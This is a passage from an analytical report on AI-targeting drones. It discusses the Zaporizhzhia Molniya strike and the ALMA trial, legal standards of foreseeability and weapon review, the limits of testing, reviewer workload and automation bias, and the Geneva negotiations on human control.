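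People had set the limits of the mission, and someone pressed a button to begin. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. A pilot stood by throughout with a working link but did not intervene. The drone still meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, since no person had to approve the strike. However, a person could have stopped the attack, which was reportedly not the case with the Bakhmut drones.

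The accounts differ on details. Scaleout, which published its version in February, says the drone was an Airolit S1 and the target types were a missile-launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The press reports name a BAE drone called ALMA and mention an engineering vehicle as a target. Scaleout elsewhere calls its part of the event the "ALMA Demo", so these are probably accounts of the same trial. BAE's press release did not mention a hit.

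Scaleout reports that its software located targets to within 1 to 2 metres and kept pursuing them when a vehicle moved or dropped out of view, despite fog and a temperature of −18 °C. It gives no figure for how often the software ranked the wrong object first. A snow-covered range with a few vehicles placed as targets is also about the easiest setting for such a choice, because there is hardly anything else the software could mistake for a target. The trial supports the claim that a small drone can carry out the whole sequence by itself, but it provides almost no evidence of how the drone would perform on a road full of lorries.

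### Crimea and Zaporizhzhia, 2026

In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza, which relays the statement, adds that nobody had reported any deaths from those attacks by late August. He is well placed to know about such tests and has little obvious reason to invent them. But without details of the area, the targets or the supervision, his statement shows only that Ukraine was pursuing the same capability as Russia.

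Much more is known about the Russian drone that killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48 in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. It was a Molniya, a small winged drone, flying in a group of about six. Ukrainian officials believe that an operator had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick out an object such as a propane tank. The drone never reached its target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that it crashed into a wall and that the wreckage killed the three people.

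The evidence comes from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, who examined this drone and others that had struck the city. Their findings do not all prove the same thing.

| What investigators reported | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group was sending radio signals | No operator was guiding them at the end |
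| The onboard computer held stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way without satellites or a pilot |
| Each of two recovered drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer able to run AI models | The drones could run recognition software |
| Readable code listed the kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack | The software could choose a target by type |

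Only the code is direct evidence of who or what chose the target. A drone without an antenna could also fly to a fixed point on a map, and the same computer could be used only for navigation. The claim that the drone selected its own target therefore depends heavily on whether Ukrainian experts read the code correctly and described it honestly. Ukraine has an obvious interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but the experts gave a specific account that other specialists could check if Ukraine let them examine the computer.

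Reporters confirmed part of this. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times journalists two similar drones that had failed to explode and were largely intact. The journalists photographed the computer inside each one, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they showed its product. Neither the code nor the computer in the drone that killed the three people has been independently confirmed. Meduza points out that the wreckage of that drone does not appear in the newspaper's article.

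Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both statements concern only Russia. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, Ukrainian drones had attacked soldiers this way two years earlier.

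The drones at Zaporizhzhia flew as a group, but there is no sign that they coordinated. They sent no radio signals, so they had no evident way to divide targets among themselves in flight. They appear to have been launched in waves against the same city, each with its own instructions, and two of them could have selected the same tank.

The software also had less freedom to choose than "fully autonomous" suggests. A person had apparently selected the petrol station, and the software had to find a suitable object there, which left far fewer possible outcomes than a search along an open road. The people died because the drone hit a building on the way, which was a failure of navigation or steering. A better target detector would not have prevented it, but a pilot with a working video link might have seen the building in time.

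## What the people responsible could foresee

The people who launched the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia could not have predicted which wall it would hit or who would be standing nearby. But anyone who sends an explosive drone through a city without a pilot can expect that it might hit a building. Whether the deaths were foreseeable depends on whether the law requires knowledge of the particular crash or only this general expectation.

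Whether harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically the harm is described, whose foresight counts, when they had to foresee it, and how likely it had to be. The loss of one bread van at 10:42 is much harder to foresee than damage to some civilian vehicle during the morning. A court may consider what the soldier actually knew, or what a reasonable soldier in the same position would have known. It judges each decision by the information available at the time, so the launch can't be careless because of a traffic report that arrived afterwards, but letting the search continue after that report may be. Some rules cover any risk of harm worth guarding against, while others require the harm to be nearly certain.

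### Four legal standards

| Standard | What must be foreseeable | Whose foresight counts | How likely the harm must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Harm of this kind | A reasonable person in the same position | Likely enough that a careful person would have acted differently |
| Proportionality rule | Civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage | Attackers using the information reasonably available to them | Harm that "may be expected" |
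| Recklessness | A risk of the harm | The accused personally | A known risk that was unjustifiable to take |
| Article 30 of the Rome Statute | The result itself | The accused personally | Practically certain, unless the accused meant to cause it |

Negligence, a lack of due care, is common in civil claims but rarely enough for a war crime. According to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), negligence is not sufficient under either the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, or Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on attacks. But some states prosecute certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others treat careless use of a weapon as a disciplinary matter.

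The proportionality rule governs attacks and is not a test of anyone's guilt. The ICRC reads the rule's phrase "may be expected" as covering all civilian harm reasonably foreseeable when attackers plan the attack and activate the weapon. This includes indirect harm, however far away or long afterwards it occurs, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity.

Recklessness requires the accused to have been aware of the risk. Additional Protocol I applies to unlawful attacks committed "wilfully", and the ICRC's commentary takes that word to include a person who isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. International tribunals have agreed, though some lawyers still dispute this reading. Many European legal systems use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees that harm is likely and goes ahead anyway, either accepting the harm or not caring about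 it.

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Bo and colleagues report that many scholars conclude recklessness is not enough. Whether *dolus eventualis* is enough remains in dispute. A reckless launch might therefore be a war crime under Additional Protocol I but not under the Rome Statute.

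The road search described earlier shows how much the choice of standard matters. With no army lorries left to find, the chance of at least one wrong match was 5% in six minutes and 39% in an hour. If a relay of drones searched for eight hours, the chance would be 98%.

A soldier who launched the one-hour search without asking about traffic may have been negligent, but was not reckless if he or she never thought of the danger to civilians. A soldier who launched it knowing how often the software erred and how busy the road was took a known risk of 39%, which is reckless unless something justified it. Only the eight-hour search comes close to the practical certainty that Article 30 requires, and only if the person who ordered it knew the figures and knew that the army lorries had gone.

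These figures are more relevant to the ban on indiscriminate attacks than to the proportionality rule, because they describe mistaken targets and the proportionality rule deals mainly with people and property near a lawful target. In the ICRC's view, an attacker breaks that ban by activating a weapon to hit military vehicles when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

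### The argument that nobody could have known

Some people argue that AI makes harm unforeseeable. They say that nobody can predict a particular output of a machine-learning system, and that people are responsible only for outputs they could have predicted, so nobody is responsible for what the system does. If they were right, there would be a responsibility gap, where a machine causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

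When a drone searches for a category of object, its behaviour is hard to predict because nobody knows at launch which images it will record, from what angle and in what light. Once training is over, its detector normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. Software that keeps learning during use is harder to predict, because the same image may later produce a different output. According to Bo and colleagues, some states have said they would never deploy weapons that learn in this way.

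Someone can be liable in negligence without having predicted the software's particular output. A cannery that skips the heating step can foresee that some tins will be dangerous, even though it can't predict which tin will poison which customer. In the same way, a company that trains a detector only on summer images can foresee mistakes in snow without knowing which lorry the software will mislabel.

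The proportionality rule doesn't require such a prediction either, because attackers have to estimate harm before it happens, and estimates are always uncertain. Recklessness doesn't require one, since taking a risk means acting without knowing how things will turn out. A soldier who fires across a busy road at a sign on the far side can be reckless without knowing whether the shot will hit a passing car.

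Article 30 comes closest to supporting the argument, since a 5% risk, or even a 39% risk, falls well short of its standard that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. But that standard requires a high probability of the result, and the person responsible needn't know who the victim will be. Someone who sets a drone to strike any vehicle on a commuter road at eight in the morning can't name the victim, but knows the strike will almost certainly kill somebody.

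The argument therefore does not hold as a general claim about responsibility, though it describes Article 30 fairly well for accidents that were possible but unlikely. These make up a large share of cases, since most people who launch an unreliable drone hope it will work.

Some failures are beyond what anyone could reasonably foresee. Bo and colleagues accept that nobody can be criminally responsible for these, because intent and knowledge both require the ability to foresee. They discuss "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in complex systems with tightly connected parts, at a rate nobody can reliably predict. The theory doesn't necessarily excuse the people who field such a system, because it gives them reason to expect that something will eventually go wrong, and so a good reason to keep the system away from civilians. But an engineer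 can't tell from the theory which part to fix, so this general expectation would rarely prove that leaving out a particular safeguard was negligent.

More failures also become foreseeable as people publish their findings. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026), a professor of international law, mentions attackers who alter a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. A developer who ignores this trick now has much less of an excuse than the first developer to encounter it might have had.

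### When several people each know part of it

Someone needed both the error rate and the number of lorries on the road to work out the 39% risk in the one-hour search. The developer may have known only the error rate, and an intelligence officer may have known only the number of lorries. If nobody combined the two figures, both people could truthfully say they didn't know the risk.

Lawyers disagree about how much the user of a weapon has to know. Some argue that users of complex weapons need a deeper technical understanding of how those weapons produce their results. Experts whom Bo and colleagues consulted thought it enough to know what effects the weapon will have in a particular attack, under normal and expected use. The second view seems more workable, because a soldier could understand how a neural network is built and still not know how often it confuses farm lorries with army ones.

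Bo and colleagues note that soldiers are also entitled to assume that developers and testers acted in good faith, for example by testing the weapon to the required standard and writing an accurate manual. A soldier who followed a manual that gave the wrong error rate would have a good defence to a charge of negligence, and attention would turn to whoever supplied the figure.

A risk can also be hard to notice even when all the information is available. People tend to trust automated systems too much and check their output too little, and a badly designed screen makes this worse. Bo and colleagues see this tendency as an obstacle to proving that users were negligent. But it is well known, so the people who design the screens and train the operators can be expected to plan for it.

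### What test results tell people

Testing turns a vague worry into a risk that people know about. Suppose a drone completes 300 trials without striking the wrong object. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With any higher failure rate, a clean record would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore give 1% as the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives a simple rule for other numbers of trials:

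Upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. The 20 is there because a 95% confidence level allows a 1-in-20 chance of a misleading result. The rule works well for 30 trials or more. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

With an upper limit of 1%, an army that flew 2,000 such missions could make around 20 wrong strikes without contradicting its test results. No number of trials without a false alarm can show that a detector's false-alarm rate is zero. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, the level needed on the public road with few targets, testers would have to try the detector on about 1,500 civilian vehicles and get no false alarms.

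The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers fly past the same three lorries 100 times each, they learn very little about lorries other than those three.

The result also applies only to the conditions tested. If 270 of the 300 clean trials took place in clear weather and 30 in fog, the upper limit is about 1.1% in clear weather but 10% in fog, and the failure rate in snow is still unknown. A manufacturer who quoted the overall figure of 1% to a buyer in a foggy region would hide most of the uncertainty.

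Test results limit what people can later claim not to have known. If a drone struck the wrong object in 6 of 30 trials in fog, everyone who read the report knew about the danger, and launching the drone in fog over a busy road begins to look reckless.

This gives people a reason not to test a drone, because testing could give them knowledge that could be used to convict them. Ignorance can be a defence where the law requires actual awareness, as with recklessness and Article 30. But it is a poor defence to negligence, because a reasonable person would have tested the drone. It is also a poor defence under the rules on precautions, because the ICRC says attackers must do everything feasible to get the information they need to assess the consequences.

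### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews, according to a 2019 estimate that Buchan cites. States usually keep their reviews secret, so more countries may conduct them, and outsiders can rarely judge how thorough the reviews are.

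The United States has not joined the Protocol. It reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and says Article 36 does not bind states outside the treaty. Buchan argues that all states must still review weapons before fielding them, because they have a separate duty to ensure respect for the law of war.

A country buying a weapon must carry out its own review and can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another country's approval. The reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so the possibility of misuse doesn't make it unlawful. They may reject the weapon, approve it or approve it with conditions. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could give commanders a checklist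 based on those results.

If a drone's manual says the drone has not passed its tests in snow, a soldier who launches it over a snow-covered village can hardly claim not to have known of the danger. Bo and colleagues report an argument that using a system outside the conditions in which it was reviewed can help prove the user's intent or knowledge.

Software that has learned from examples is harder to review than a new artillery shell. Buchan argues that a good test record may not be enough, because without a technical explanation the weapon's compliance "may be more luck than judgement". Reviewers of a drone that searches for lorries would need to know where and in which seasons its training images were taken, how often it flagged civilian vehicles in each kind of weather, and how many independent trials support those figures. They would also want to know whether an enemy could fool the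 drone or tamper with its software, and whether the software keeps learning after delivery.

Buchan suggests that if the developers can't give satisfactory answers, reviewers might restrict the weapon to defensive use or predictable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. If no restriction is adequate, the state is not allowed to field the weapon. Requiring direct human control would remove the main military attraction of a drone built to work without a radio link, so developers have a strong practical reason to produce good test results.

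### Reviewing a model after an update

Lawyers disagree about when changed software counts as a new weapon. Buchan would require another review after a material change, judged case by case, but not after a minor one, such as making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient. Australia plans to keep reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their lives. The ICRC requires a new review whenever a change, including one caused by machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or engages targets.

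Retraining a detector on recent footage seems to meet the ICRC's test, because its purpose is to change what the software recognises. Under Buchan's test, the answer would depend on what changed, which nobody can tell from the size of the update. An update that teaches a drone to recognise one more pattern of camouflage might look minor, but it could also make the software label farm lorries with patterned covers as military.

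After each update, an army could repeat its test flights, which would be slow, or run the new model on a large set of recorded images within hours. Recorded images can show whether recognition has become worse, but they can't reveal faults in steering or navigation. Amazon's drone crashes in Oregon followed a software update and involved a false height reading, which a test of package or person recognition would not have caught.

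Reviewers could sensibly set limits before any update, such as a maximum false-alarm rate for civilian lorries in each kind of weather. An update that stayed within those limits when tested on fresh images could go ahead quickly, and one that exceeded them would need a full review. The test would still miss faults that the images didn't cover, so a unit moving from farmland to a city would need new images.

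### Is an unpredictable weapon unlawful?

In the ICRC's view, the legal duty to assess every possible strike before activating a weapon includes accounting for any reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances before the strike. It says users also have to understand how the sensors work, what matches the target profile, how the weapon might malfunction and how the enemy might deceive it. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs, where a commander has to know whether a bomb uses GPS or a laser to judge whether jamming or smoke will send it astray.

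The ICRC considers using a weapon equivalent to firing blind if people can't understand, predict or explain its output. It distinguishes two ways in which the use of a weapon can be unlawful. The law bans a weapon outright as indiscriminate by nature if nobody could direct it at a military target or limit its effects in the circumstances for which it is intended. Using a more predictable weapon may still be unlawful in a particular situation, for example if the user doesn't know what else on the road could trigger it.

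The ICRC applies the stricter conclusion to software that can change how it works after an attack has begun. It takes a similar view of complex groups of drones whose joint behaviour can be predicted only in terms of probability. It finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a group.

Critics can reply that commanders have always relied on probabilities. An artillery crew can't predict exactly where each shell will land, but test firings show how widely shells scatter at a given range, so a commander can decide how close to a village the guns may fire. The proportionality rule refers to harm that "may be expected", which suggests a reasonable estimate. If the law required certainty that every possible strike would be lawful, no weapon with an error rate above zero could pass, and testing can't prove that a rate is zero.

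*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a weapon is reliable or unreliable only for a given task and user. On that view, a detector that makes too many mistakes on a public road might be reliable enough against warships in an empty stretch of sea, and a general ban on unpredictable AI would treat the two uses alike.

The comparison with artillery is a good answer to the demand for certainty, but it has limits. Shells scatter around the point the crew aimed at, whereas a detector can mistake a similar-looking object for a target even a kilometre from the nearest soldier. A detector's error rate can also change severalfold with the weather or the local traffic, while the scatter of shells stays fairly stable from one valley to the next once the crew has allowed for wind and height. Commanders may use statistics for both weapons, but a drone's test results become unreliable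 much sooner when conditions change.

Explanations of how a detector works can also help people foresee mistakes that its tests did not cover. Suppose engineers discover that a detector recognises military lorries mainly by their canvas covers. They can then predict that it will make many mistakes on market day, when traders arrive in covered lorries, even if no test included a market. Without that explanation, the users would have only the error rate from the roads used in testing. Using a drone with an excellent but unexplained record might be lawful in conditions very close to those of its tests, but much harder to justify anywhere else.

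The ICRC's position may be less demanding in practice than it first appears. It refers to "reasonably foreseeable" changes, and its proposed treaty rule refers to users being "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. Boulanin and colleagues also treat foreseeability as a matter of degree, and conclude that a weapon whose effects people can't sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence is enough and whether good statistics can make up for a missing explanation.

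Diplomats have not settled this either. Early in 2026, some participants in the Geneva talks complained that a draft had lost previously agreed wording on predictability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the draft report of July 2026 included such wording. That draft would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also called for tests in realistic and varied surroundings, and for target selection to be "adequately" predictable and reliable.

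The draft gives no figure for "adequately", and the United States has resisted fixed thresholds on human judgement and control that could constrain its military operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The November conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Jurist reports that states put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding.

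### Fielding a poorly tested drone

People who use a drone that nobody has tested properly may be at fault for using it at all, much as a driver who falls asleep and crashes may be at fault for having set out exhausted. When the drone strikes a bread van, its users may have had no way to foresee that strike, but they could have known months earlier that they had no idea how often it would strike civilian vehicles. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility for a weapon whose design keeps users from foreseeing its effects, and ask whether fielding it would be lawful in the first place.

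This is a good argument for negligence, since a careful person tests dangerous equipment before using it near other people. It also fits the ICRC's view that activating a weapon without knowing what could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. Recklessness is less clear, because a commander who has read that a drone has never flown over a town, and sends it over one, knows there is a danger but not how large it is. A court could reasonably treat that as awareness of a risk, especially if the commander had time to ask for a test. The argument fails under Article 30, because someone who doesn't know what a drone will do is not aware that it will kill civilians.

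The defence may argue that testing would have made no difference. The strength of this argument depends on how often the fault appears. The next table assumes 300 independent trials in the same conditions as the accident.

| How often the fault appears | Chance that 300 trials would reveal it |
|---|---|
| 1 flight in 20 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 flight in 100 | 95% |
| 1 flight in 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 flight in 10,000 | 3% |

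If the drone strikes the wrong object once in every 20 flights, a manufacturer who skipped the trials can't plausibly claim that 300 of them would have missed the problem. If the fault appears once in 10,000 flights, 300 trials would probably have missed it, and the failure to test may not have caused the harm. A court would still have to decide whether 300 trials would have been enough for a weapon that the army meant to launch thousands of times.

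How much testing is reasonable also depends on where the army will use the drone and what other weapons it could use. An army under attack can't always wait for 3,000 trials, and the law requires only feasible precautions. A poorly tested drone may pose little risk to civilians on a stretch of front where there are none, although it could still attack wounded or surrendering soldiers. Commanders may also argue that the alternative is unguided artillery, which could kill more civilians. That could be true, but without test results for the drone they have no good way to compare the two.

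A fault that careful testing would have missed can become foreseeable after the first accident. Suppose one battalion's drones attack farm lorries on Monday and another battalion launches the same model over farmland on Tuesday. If the second commander knew about the attack, the launch is hard to excuse. If the commander didn't know because the army has no system for reporting such failures, the commander may have a good defence, but the people who decided not to set up a reporting system have a much weaker defence.

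## What the people responsible could control

Developers settle much of what a drone will do months before launch, when they design and train the software. People control other things at launch or during the flight. For example, a commander who learns before launch that a drone model attacks farm lorries can ground the drones, send them somewhere without farms, or let them search for six minutes instead of an hour. If the drones are already in the air without a radio link, it is too late to do any of these.

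### Before launch

In a category search, the people responsible can limit the kind of target, the area, the duration and the confidence threshold, and the effects of these limits multiply. In the road search described earlier, a drone that examined 100 civilian lorries in an hour had a 39% chance of at least one wrong match. If the commander halves both the length of road and the time, the drone examines about 25 lorries. If a higher threshold also halves the rate of wrong matches, from 0.5% to 0.25%, the chance falls to 6%.

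These limits make the drone less useful militarily, because a higher threshold makes it miss more army lorries and a short search may find none. Searching at a quieter hour can reduce the risk with less loss of usefulness. If only ten civilian lorries an hour use the road at night, an hour's search with the original settings carries a risk of about 5%, provided the detector works as well in the dark as by day.

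The kind of target affects how long a judgement made at launch stays valid. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships, because the legal status of these objects is unlikely to change before the strike.

According to the ICRC, armed forces already keep most autonomous weapons other than mines away from civilians and under human supervision. A drone searching a public road without a link to its operator would depart greatly from that practice.

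### During the flight

While the communications link works, people can watch the drone, shrink its search area, refuse a strike or call it back. Designers can let people refuse a strike in two ways. With an approval system, the drone strikes only if a person says yes, while with a veto system it strikes unless a person says no in time. Of the two, only the drone with the veto system is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

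| Degree | What people can do while the link works | What remains once jamming cuts the link |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Steer, hold back or abandon the task | The programmed response to a lost link, such as landing or flying home |
| Assisted flight | Choose or refuse the target or task, change the route | The planned route and boundary; no new choice of target |
| Lock-on | Correct or cancel the lock, if the drone accepts such commands | The choice already made and the programmed response to a lost target |
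| Category search | Veto a strike, change the limits, recall the drone | The target profile, boundary, time limit and threshold |
| Group search | The same for every drone, as far as people can keep up | The same limits, plus any cap on strikes that each drone can apply alone |

Jamming usually stops a remotely piloted drone from attacking, but a drone that searches for a category of target can attack without a link to its operators, so jamming it stops them from cancelling the attack. Developers could program the drone to end its search whenever the link fails, but customers buy it mainly because it can keep searching without one.

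When drones search as a group, a cap on their total strikes depends on a shared count. If a commander allows ten drones four strikes in total and jamming cuts them off from one another, all ten could strike while each had still recorded fewer than four. To keep the cap, the commander would have to divide the strikes among the drones in advance, for example by allowing four drones one strike each and the other six none.

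A live link isn't always the best measure of control. At the Geneva talks that ended in September 2026, the ICRC told states that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, according to a machine-made transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). By that measure, a soldier who releases a drone for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea may have more control than one who watches five video feeds from a crowded town.

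### How much one person can review

If five drones each send three requests a minute and a reviewer needs six seconds for each request, one minute's requests take 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 seconds to review. A single reviewer would have to spend only four seconds on each request or leave a third of them unanswered.

Even a smaller load causes delays, because requests arrive in bunches. If they arrive at random, a standard result from the mathematics of queues gives the average wait before a review starts:

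Average wait = load × review time ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

The load is the share of each minute the reviewer spends reviewing. The last column of the table is the sum of the wait, the six-second review and a 2.5-second link delay, which is in line with the delays from Ukraine mentioned earlier.

| Drones per reviewer | Review needed per minute | Average wait | Average time until the drone has an answer |
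|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 36 seconds | 5 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 3 | 54 seconds | 27 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 4 | 72 seconds | Grows by 12 seconds every minute | Keeps growing |
| 5 | 90 seconds | Grows by 30 seconds every minute | Keeps growing |

A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 300 metres in 12 seconds. If it requests review at that distance and keeps flying, a reviewer handling one drone can usually stop it with about two seconds to spare. With two drones, the average veto arrives a second too late. With five, a request sent after ten minutes would wait about five minutes for review.

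A second reviewer shortens the average wait considerably, to roughly 4 seconds if the two share the requests from all five drones. But a six-second check may be too short to tell an army lorry from a farmer's army-surplus one. If a careful check takes 20 seconds, the requests from a single drone take up all of a reviewer's time.

When a reviewer is overloaded, the army loses some chances to attack under an approval system, but under a veto system, strikes go ahead that nobody has checked. The reviewer could fairly say that there was no time to look. Whoever assigned five drones to one reviewer would have a much weaker excuse, because they could have predicted the overload by multiplying three numbers.

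Some weapons leave no time for review. Singapore's delegation gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. This is a good reason not to require a human veto for every weapon, but it is a weaker reason to do without one for a drone that circles over a road for an hour, because that drone can usually wait for a person's decision.

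### Trusting the machine too much

A reviewer with plenty of time may still agree with the machine too readily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

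If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could leave them more trusting than no course would. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the stakes feel more real in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw a series of pictures marked as friend or enemy, then had to decide whether to fire when one reappeared without its mark. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their decision. When the robot disagreed with them, they did so in well over half of cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

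The pictures disappeared quickly, so participants had good reason to doubt their memory and may have deferred more than someone watching a clear, steady video would. A reviewer looking at a lorry only 20 pixels long is in much the same position.

Over-reliance on the detector matters most where false alarms are common. On the public road in the earlier example, the detector flagged 67 of 1,000 vehicles, and 49 of those were civilian. A reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes would wrongly approve about 5 of the civilian alarms, while one who catches 40% would approve about 29. In the military column, only 5 of 815 alarms were wrong. A reviewer who learned the job there could approve more than 150 alarms in a row without seeing a mistake, and would be badly prepared for the public road.

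A signature on every strike is therefore weak evidence of control. A court would learn more from how long the reviewer spent on each request and how often the reviewer refused one. If the reviewer should have refused 49 of 67 requests but refused only two, the reviews had very little effect.

### Over the life of the system

Designers decide whether the operator has an abort button and what the reviewer's screen shows, such as only a percentage or a close-up with the surrounding street. They can also lock the category-search function so that only a senior officer can switch it on. After delivery, armed forces can still test an update before installing it or return to the previous version.

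The British delegation argued in Geneva that too much focus on responsibility at one point in a weapon's life would miss these forms of control. This is a strong argument, because decisions made before a weapon is used can prevent thousands of bad strikes. But the people making them can't know that a wedding party will be on a particular road. Bangladesh's delegation warned that if the rules accepted indirect control, human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural". That could happen if ten people each controlled one setting and nobody considered the attack as a whole.

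### When an attack begins

In the ICRC's view, an attack begins at activation, so the whole legal assessment comes before the drone starts searching. The treaty wording allows other views because Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which could cover the launch of an armed drone or only the strike.

The ICRC acknowledges the disagreement. It says that a weapon that strikes six times makes six separate attacks, all of which begin at activation. One reason it gives is that no human has to make an assessment after activation. It also cites treaty rules on mines as a precedent, since several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

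Suppose a soldier activates a drone's search at 09:00 for a model of bus that an enemy army is using to carry troops. The troops get off at 09:20, the bus goes back to civilian use, and the drone destroys it at 09:30. In the ICRC's view, the soldier had to consider at 09:00 whether such a change before the search ended was reasonably foreseeable. If it was, the soldier should have chosen a shorter search or a different weapon.

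On another view, the attack begins only when the software selects the bus at 09:30, when no person is assessing anything. This could mean that a person must be available at 09:30 to make the judgement, which would rule out searches without a link. It could instead mean that the launch was only preparation, so the rules on attack would not apply to the soldier. This second conclusion is weak, because several of those rules bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a soldier who launches an armed drone is surely planning one.

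A lawyer could also treat the whole operation as a single attack. If a group of drones destroys six army lorries and one of the strikes also kills four civilians, the deaths may be excessive when weighed against one lorry but not against six. Some states already say that military advantage must be judged for an attack as a whole. For drones, this would make it easier to excuse the strike that killed the civilians by citing the other five, even though a person choosing each target could have left that lorry alone.

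The ICRC's approach also leaves it unclear whether a soldier who activates a drone among civilian vehicles has broken the rule against indiscriminate attacks if the drone strikes nothing. If each strike is an attack, a drone that searches a busy market road and finds no target may never have attacked anyone. Yet the ICRC says that activating a weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it would amount to an indiscriminate attack.

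### Two standards for human control

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, or even a working communications link to the weapon. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further human input. A commander could therefore exercise all the required judgement before launch, if a review found that appropriate for the weapon and its use.

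The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, but no new version was public by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua that relays The Washington Post.

Campaigners and the ICRC prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". States have not agreed on a definition, and the phrase can cover anything from a person approving every strike to tight limits set at launch. The word "meaningful" is useful because it leads people to ask whether the person could have changed the result. One reviewer with a veto over five busy drones would satisfy a rule that only required a human in the loop, but would struggle to pass this test.

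### The text the experts agreed in Geneva

The third standard comes from the expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages its target, or sometimes allows people to exercise control beforehand. Much of the later argument over wording was about that question.

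Earlier drafts required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the phrase had become "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest that people must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Greece accepted it because the text made clear that people exercise the control. A court that later relied on the new phrase would have to choose between the two governments' readings.

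States also disagreed about how firm the practical measures should be. The ICRC said all of them were a minimum, and pointed out that the draft set no figure for the size of an area or the length of a search. On that reading, an army would have to apply every measure, though the details could vary from one weapon to another. Canada did not think states should be obliged to apply all the measures and wanted them to choose according to the circumstances. An army could then set a tight boundary and do without a veto.

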